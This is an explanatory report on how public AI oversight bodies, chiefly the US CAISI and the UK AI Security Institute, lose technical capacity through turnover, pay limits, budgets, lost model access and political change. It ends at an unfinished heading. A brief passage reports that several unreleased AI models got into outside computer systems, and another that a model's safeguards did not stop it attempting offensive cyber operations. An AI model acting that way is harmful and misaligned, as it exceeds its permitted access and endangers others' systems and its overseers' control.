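# How public AI oversight bodies lose technical capacity over time

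## What technical capacity is and how a public body can lose it

Technical capacity is a public body's ability to judge for itself whether a technology is safe. Aviation authorities, drug regulators and nuclear inspectorates have needed it for decades. Governments have tried to build it for artificial intelligence too since November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Their main focus has been frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models know far more about them than anyone else, so a government without its own experts has to take a developer's word for what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

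An oversight body (any public body that tests, advises on or regulates a technology, with or without legal powers) can also lose its technical capacity over time. A government can set one up within months, and the body can then keep its name, offices and duties long after the people who understood the subject have left.

### Four parts that depend on one another

Technical capacity has four parts. Skilled staff design tests and interpret the results. Tools, including test software and a great deal of computing power, let staff run those tests at a useful scale. Access covers the model itself, preferably before release (pre-deployment access), and the developer's records of how it behaves. Institutional memory is the body's knowledge of its own past, including what earlier tests found, which methods turned out to mislead, and what a company promised two years ago.

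When a public body lacks one part of technical capacity, the other parts lose most of their value. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, gave supervisors access by requiring large banks to disclose their internal risk models. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on what governments need to govern digital systems, the regulators lacked the skill to check whether those models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis.

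Skilled staff also need access to the systems and data they assess. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) used a literature review and 14 expert interviews to examine whether outsiders could use public traces to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It concluded that this was partly feasible, but many of the most informative traces, such as a company's internal usage logs, never leave the company. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), said that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also said that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A government that loses the ability to run those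 tests therefore cannot simply buy them from a private evaluator.

Staff who have access to a model but no computing power can try some prompts by hand, but this reveals little about how the model behaves over a long, multi-step task. Institutional memory is the easiest part of technical capacity to overlook, since its loss is less visible than a vacant post. A team without it can test this year's model competently and find a failure, but not know whether the developer explained away the same failure last year.

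*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity capacity, summarises recent work that divides capacity differently, into infrastructure and access, technical talent, participation in global forums, and the institutional capacity to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. That division suits countries that have yet to build capacity, but institutional memory needs a separate category when a body is losing capacity it once had.

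Published measures can entirely miss a loss of technical capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national arrangements, assesses research and risk-assessment capacity partly by whether a national research institution or programme exists, whether government funds safety research, and whether a public body has published a risk method and, since 2024, a research report. A country that met these criteria would still meet them after losing most of its evaluators. The scale in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is more relevant to capacity. Its highest level for resources requires substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding, specific high-level expertise, and plans for recruiting, retaining and training staff, although these are still commitments on paper.

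### Institutes that test and regulators that compel

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, usually without power to compel developers. A regulator can keep a product off the market, punish a breach and order a firm to hand over information. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The UK government said at the start that its institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can exercise legal powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

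An institute can only report a worrying result, and ministers and companies decide whether to act on it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's House of Commons report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), developers who cooperate only by choice can still withhold a model until its launch, keep incidents to themselves, or do nothing when a public body's view of a model's safety conflicts with their own.

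The law can therefore protect a regulator's access during a dispute with a firm, while an institute loses access if the firm withdraws its consent. But legal power does not create expertise by itself, as the banking supervisors found. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, concludes that a central AI safety body needs both concentrated technical expertise and regulatory authority, and that no jurisdiction yet has a body of the kind it describes.

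### The channels of loss

Capacity can drain away through at least six channels.

- A pay gap with industry. Firms that build a technology can usually outbid the state for the people who understand it, so the public body recruits fewer of them and keeps them for less time. The gap does not always decide the matter: Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on salaries below the private sector's.
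- Budgets that stand still while the industry grows. Nobody cuts anything, yet each inspector has more to inspect, and the tools fall behind the products.
- Delegation, which means letting the regulated firm, or a test house it pays, carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. This saves money at first. Over the years the regulator's own staff stop doing the work that taught them how to judge it.
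- The revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the firms it oversees. It takes skill out and can also bring skill in, and researchers disagree about its net effect.
- Political removal. A government can abolish a body, move it or give it a different job. AISI has no basis in legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, attributes the changes in its scope to political rather than technical decisions.
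- Loss of access. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. A body in that position can have all its staff and equipment in place and nothing new to examine.

Losing capacity in one way can lead to losing it in another. Evaluators who cannot access the newest models have less reason to put up with public-sector pay, and if they leave, the body has more reason to delegate their work.

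### Losing capacity and being captured

A public body can lose capacity in any of these ways without anyone acting in bad faith or favouring the industry. Loss of capacity therefore differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein did pioneering work on regulatory capture in the 1950s, but the economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known statement in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, which is then designed and run mainly for their benefit. An industry may want the state to use its power to coerce, which no firm has, to provide subsidies, keep out new rivals, curb substitute products or fix prices. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines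 and had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which were looser where farms had more trucks and where roads were better. Limits were also looser where the average railway haul was longer, because trucks competed less with railways over long distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

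*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), the main review of the later literature, covers models of revolving doors, lobbying through information and coercive pressure. Its central model has three tiers (a political principal, a regulator and a firm), and the firm knows things that the principal does not. In models of this type, capture typically means that the regulator discovers something inconvenient to the firm and keeps quiet about it in return for a favour. This requires a regulator competent enough to discover something the firm wants kept quiet.

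*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars following Stigler have diagnosed capture too easily, by looking at who gained from a rule and inferring that they had arranged it. It defines capture as regulation being consistently turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Drift, coincidence and mistakes do not count, even when a firm profits from them. The book acknowledges that this strict definition may miss some real cases. It also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

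By this standard, an honest inspector has not been captured if they approve a dangerous design because nobody in the office could follow the calculations. Stricter ethics rules would not prevent that mistake. A body full of first-rate engineers can still favour the firms it regulates, and hiring more engineers would not by itself correct that bias.

In practice, a weak agency can be hard to tell from a captured one, because weakness invites influence. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, observes that American administrative law does nothing to limit the flow of information into an agency, which gives participants an incentive to swamp it with complex material. *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017) formally models the extreme case, in which the firm holds the knowledge, the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm,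 and regulators depend heavily on the industry's willingness to regulate itself. An agency in that position may adopt the industry's view because it has no other, and from outside this looks much like capture. Araujo and colleagues report a similar concern about AI safety institutes, whose close relationship with industry has been productive but, according to critics, might affect their impartiality.

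### What turnover does to experience

How fast a public body loses staff and institutional memory depends largely on its turnover rate (the share of staff who leave in a year) and how long it takes to replace them. Suppose a body has a fixed number of posts, a constant share q of its staff leaves each year regardless of length of service, and every vacancy takes h years to fill.

If a share q of the staff leaves each year, the share with at least k years in the job is (1 − q)^k, because these are the people who were there k years ago and have stayed since. If F posts are filled, qF people leave each year. Each departure leaves a post empty for h years, so qhF posts are empty at any moment. The body has F + qhF posts in total, so the empty share is qh/(1 + qh).

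| | 10% turnover, three months to hire | 30% turnover, nine months to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with at least three years in the job | 73% | 34% |
| Posts standing empty | about 2% | about 18% |
| Experienced people per 100 posts | 71 | 28 |

The two bodies look the same on an organisation chart. Faster hiring would help the second one less than its managers might hope. If it filled vacancies in three months instead of nine, the share of posts that are empty would fall to about 7%, but the share of staff with three years' experience would stay at 34%, because recruits arrive with none. The number of experienced people per 100 posts would rise only from 28 to 32.

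The example is simplified. It counts only years in the job, but a recruit who has just left a leading AI developer may know more about current models than a colleague with ten years' service. It applies the same leaving rate to everyone, but newcomers often leave sooner than long-serving staff, and when they do, more long-serving staff remain than the formula predicts. It also leaves out the time experienced staff spend training their replacements.

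Above all, it assumes that leavers are no better than stayers, but the people industry most wants are the most likely to get an offer. Suppose a fifth of all recruits are in that group and 60% of them leave each year, while about 27% of the other recruits do. Overall turnover is still 30%, but the sought-after group shrinks to a tenth of the staff, and to fewer than one in fifty of those with three years in the job. The share of all staff with three years' experience rises slightly, from 34% to 36%, so the personnel figures would look a little better even though the body had lost nearly all of its best experienced people.

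## The US AI testing centre: a small budget and changing leadership

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the name used below for all periods) from June 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Since early 2025 it has lost three directors and most of its freedom to publish. In 2026 it also lost much of its say in decisions about new models, though there is less evidence that it has lost its testers.

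### Creation and a first threat of closure

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the institute soon afterwards. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but this did not abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025).

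Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was one of the institute's early recruits and became its head of AI safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that he was still there in July 2026 and that CAISI was widely credited with having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. These are mostly recent hires, whom the government can dismiss more easily than established civil servants. An institute barely a year old consists largely of recent hires, so the cut would affect it much more than NIST's older laboratories. Fortune, citing Axios and Bloomberg, reported that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff might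 be cut, and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

That forecast was wrong. The articles described plans and do not show how many of the institute's own staff left. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, and NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's primary point of contact within the government. The new name dropped "Safety", but two sources familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave it the new job of studying Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

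### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided on someone else. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded at the time. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), The Hill reported that the White House had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic four days after he started. The Washington Post gave a similar reason, according to MeriTalk's summary. The explanation is plausible because the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

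If the reports are right, the episode could also affect later appointments. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the people who know most about testing them have often worked at one. CAISI will have fewer candidates to choose from if having worked at one of these companies can disqualify someone whenever that company is in a dispute with the government.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced manager of public science. He had held posts at the Office of Naval Research, directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, and spent three years at the research organisation MITRE (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, and an unnamed department official said the appointment had always been temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

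NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting director, after less than three weeks in charge of NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Ten million dollars and no statute

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer reported a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times CAISI's funding, because it counted $15 million for CAISI. That figure included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades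 to government computer systems. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

By a rough calculation, these sums can pay for few people, even if CAISI spends nothing on computing power or anything else. This assumes that each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads.

| Annual funding | Status | Most staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
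| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 40 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 60 |
| $20 million | In a House committee bill | 80 |
| $100 million | In an amendment that its sponsor withdrew | 400 |

There are few public figures on CAISI's actual staffing. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many people as CAISI. The Associated Press wrote that CAISI "has experienced departures", but not how many or from which teams. This is not enough information to calculate a turnover rate or tell whether those who left were the people who knew most about testing.

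CAISI also has to recruit under a federal cap on most civil-service salaries, which was $195,200 in 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers experts guest-researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs. Guests usually stay on another employer's payroll, which avoids the cap, but they take what they have learned with them when they go back.

As of July 2026, no statute set out CAISI's duties, so a president or Commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress, and Congress could cut off its funding by not renewing a yearly appropriation. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but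 Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for this bill. According to the same article, legal status should also help with recruitment, since people are more likely to join a body they expect to last.

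CAISI's access to models has no firmer basis. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. CAISI later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them and did not explain why. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies agreed to, though it does not show that the agreements ended.

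### A larger government role in releasing models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require these reviews, but could build a voluntary system from the existing tools of CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

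Trump's executive order of 2 June chose a voluntary system but gave the main role to other agencies. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the development of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.
- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
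- Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce secretary through NIST's director, but it does not mention CAISI. It covers only cyber capabilities, whereas an AI safety institute would normally also look at other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

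Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The dates that follow come from a letter by five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for a broad launch in early July.

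The government could now delay a model in practice, whatever the June order said about licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* had called the order timid, which is a fair reading of its text, but the export controls made "voluntary" requests harder to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers will now comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with the left-leaning Center for American Progress, likewise called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

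CAISI had little influence on any of this, even though its own department issued the order to Anthropic. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. The Cato Institute writes that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that when access partly resumed, Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

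Transformer also found that the safety documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with these models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since companies choose what to include and CAISI may have shared findings in confidence. There is clearer evidence that CAISI is absent from the new cyber work. According to PYMNTS's summary of a CNBC report, the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle.

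The administration reportedly completed the voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's cyber office later refused to release key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that CAISI plays a role in the framework. Outsiders cannot judge how large that role is without the text.

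### The end of most public reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. By November the Associated Press was reporting the pause as fact.

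The halt was only partial. In July NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the British institute, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cites both this assessment and reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had specifically asked for that work.

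In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help later researchers. Published reports also protect institutional memory, because colleagues, successors and foreign institutes can look up what CAISI tested and how, and can point out mistakes. A classified archive may preserve the same information, but far fewer people can learn from it or correct it.

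### Closer to the White House

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The president prefers "super intelligence". CAISI's third name was in use within two weeks, probably because of the order.

The change in who CAISI's staff report to matters more, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would put the arrangement around April, before the June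 order. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The accounts all describe a larger White House role in running CAISI, but they differ on whether officials were changing jobs or only reporting lines.

Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Events in June give the second view some support, because White House officials and cabinet members decided what happened to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that one of them, chief of staff Susie Wiles, had not usually been involved in day-to-day AI policy. Testers who worked closer to such people might at least be heard. But CAISI's allocation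 was still $10 million in November, and moving three senior people out of such a small body could leave its remaining staff with less direction.

The pause in publication also makes the critics' fear harder to test. When CAISI published its results, outside researchers could compare them with their own and notice if a finding had become milder. Without regular reports, they would have little way of telling whether the White House had edited CAISI's conclusions.

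### What Congress asked in August

The five senators, all Democrats, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. They asked which agencies judge a model's risk and decide on its release, and what part CAISI plays. They also asked what standards and legal powers the administration uses, whether independent experts can take part in testing, and how a company can challenge a decision. The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but they objected to decisions that nobody could predict or check, and called for a framework in law.

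Khanna's letter of 13 August dealt more directly with CAISI. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the testing agreements from the website and the block on reports, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna also wrote that the White House had ousted Fall, which goes further than the Commerce Department's account of a temporary appointment.

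Two Republican senators also raised concerns, but neither wrote to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Budd sent his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about oversight of unreleased models, after several of them had got into outside computer systems (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

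## The UK AI Security Institute: specialist pay without legal powers

The British institute has avoided most of CAISI's troubles. It started with £100 million, its budget is several times CAISI's, and governments of both main parties have supported it. Its own weaknesses are that it hires many senior specialists for only two years at a time and can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

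### Hiring without open competition

British departments must normally fill civil service posts by fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces that rule. In 2024, AISI asked it for an exception. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted are among the most heavily recruited in their fields and normally expect to start work within a week of applying.

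The two bodies agreed on a "class approval", which covers a type of post instead of a named person. It works in five steps:

1. The department makes a business case. The science department (DSIT), which houses AISI, argued that it had to build the team quickly to meet an urgent goal and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission grants an exception under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which allows one where the needs of the civil service justify it.
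3. The Commission sets conditions on the kind of role and the method of selection. For AISI these included technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI chooses its own candidates and appoints them for a fixed period, without asking permission each time.
5. AISI reports the appointments to the Commission, which publishes the senior ones every six months, leaving out names that have to stay confidential.

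The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the same route to other organisations. It calls the pilot a success, but it gives evidence only about recruitment, not about how long people stay.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has a demanding selection process. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical posts should expect one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. People of almost any nationality can apply for these posts, and AISI sponsors visas. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules.

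Security vetting limits what this openness can achieve. Not every post needs clearance, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who moves to London for a 24-month post may therefore qualify for the lower levels only as the post ends. This hampers AISI's national-security tests, which depend on very sensitive knowledge.

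### What the institute pays

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. It also makes a generous pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. If a specialist had a base salary of £70,000 and an allowance of £50,000, AISI would contribute about £20,300 a year, or 17% of total pay. The pension therefore does less to help AISI compete with industry as the allowance becomes a larger share of pay.

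The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* gives an indirect idea of how high AISI's pay goes. It covers people whose salary or grade reaches the level of a director in the senior civil service, where salaries start at around £100,000. Fifteen AISI appointees appear in it for April to October 2025. Some have management titles, such as head of testing, but two are software engineers and two are research engineers. An ordinary department would rarely pay an engineer that much.

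Pay outside the technical teams looks much more like pay in the rest of the civil service. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* offers £44,620 for work on pay and retention, including the technical allowance and "non-standard reward approaches". It describes these as top priorities for AISI's director and chief technical officer, which suggests that the present package is not keeping everyone AISI wants to keep. The postholder will also have to deal with senior officials across government, so AISI evidently cannot settle its pay alone.

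### More money, and a technical team of about a hundred

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. In October 2026 the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, 2026). These figures suggest that the technical team grew only modestly in 14 months, despite a fast hiring route. However, the minister's figure is too imprecise to calculate growth reliably, and the two figures may count different people. The totals also don't show whether AISI hired few people in that time or hired many and lost nearly as many.

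Money is unlikely to be the main constraint now. On 24 October, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards, but gave no annual figure (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the American comparisons in the previous section are right, AISI's current budget is roughly £60 million to £70 million a year, so the new money equals nearly two years of spending. Spread over three years, it would raise the budget by more than half.

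This funding can pay for computing power and more posts, but it does not by itself allow AISI to pay each person more. The same announcement includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure, and both will probably compete with AISI for some of the same staff.

AISI's workload is growing as well. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offers its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and would keep it out of research funding and public-sector AI projects. But they also suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers,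 which would take up the same staff's time.

### When the two-year terms end

All 15 senior appointees in the Commission's 2025 records have 24-month terms. If they started around the time AISI reported them, their terms will end between about April and October 2027. The exception allows only temporary appointments, so anyone who wants to stay will need either a further exception or a post won in open competition, the procedure AISI set out to avoid when it hired them.

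How much this matters depends on how many staff stay when their terms end. Suppose everyone has a two-year term, nobody leaves early, and the end dates are spread evenly. Half the staff then reach the end of a term each year. If a share r of them stay on, annual turnover is (1 − r)/2. In the long run, the share of staff with at least two years' experience is r, and the share with at least four years' is r².

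| Share who stay on after each term | Turnover rate | At least two years' experience | At least four years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 4% |

AISI's position is less extreme than this, since it also has staff on other contracts. Outsiders cannot tell which row is closest, because the Commission's records show appointments but not renewals or departures, and AISI does not appear to publish its turnover rate or where its leavers go. Its careers page does show two senior departures, describing Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director.

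Fixed terms could keep AISI's methods current, because knowledge of frontier models dates quickly and turnover brings in people fresh from industry or university. AISI would then have to keep its institutional memory in documents and software instead of people. It has already done some of this with Inspect, its open-source software for running tests. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect. Software preserves a test's method, but it is less likely to preserve a tester's doubts about the result, or what a developer said in a meeting about fixing a fault.

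### Seventeen days without new models

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, a request Politico reported on 24 September 2026. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

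On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, and the reversal signalled a softer American stance on international safety work.

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. It does not establish when the companies stopped or resumed sending models, and the trouble may have begun before the first report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

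The White House had only made a request, but after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, neither company had much reason to risk refusing. The developers' willingness to cooperate with AISI turned out to depend on the goodwill of a foreign government.

During such a gap, AISI can still study models that are already public, but it loses the chance to find faults that the developer could fix before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A longer gap would probably hurt recruitment too, since AISI's careers page lists pre-release access to several frontier models among the reasons to join.

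### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

AISI's dependence on the companies also makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. The best-documented recent case involves another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the prime minister on AI and represented him at the 2023 summit where Britain launched its institute. A week after the summit, Clifford gave evidence to MPs about AI policy (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

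According to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald, officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). In August they decided that he could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to its advantage. The public learned of the new job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, describing the post as a global lobbying role and the overlap between the two roles as "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

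Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. McDonald let him stay until 6 November for an orderly handover, under tighter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process for handling such conflicts.

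Officials set real conditions before the news was public, but their judgement that Clifford could do both jobs lasted only four days once people knew about it. The safeguards also relied heavily on Clifford himself, because colleagues can see whether a chair leaves the room for a decision but cannot easily tell whether he uses what he already knows. McDonald's account mentions no waiting period between the public role and the private one.

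Departing AISI testers may have worked with unreleased models from several competing companies, which are also among their most likely next employers. A long ban on joining those companies would protect the companies' secrets and AISI's independence, but it would also put off recruits who know from the start that their post lasts two years.

The government's dealings with the companies create a milder conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits do not go to AISI, but they give ministers a reason to avoid a dispute with either firm.

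### Would a statute help?

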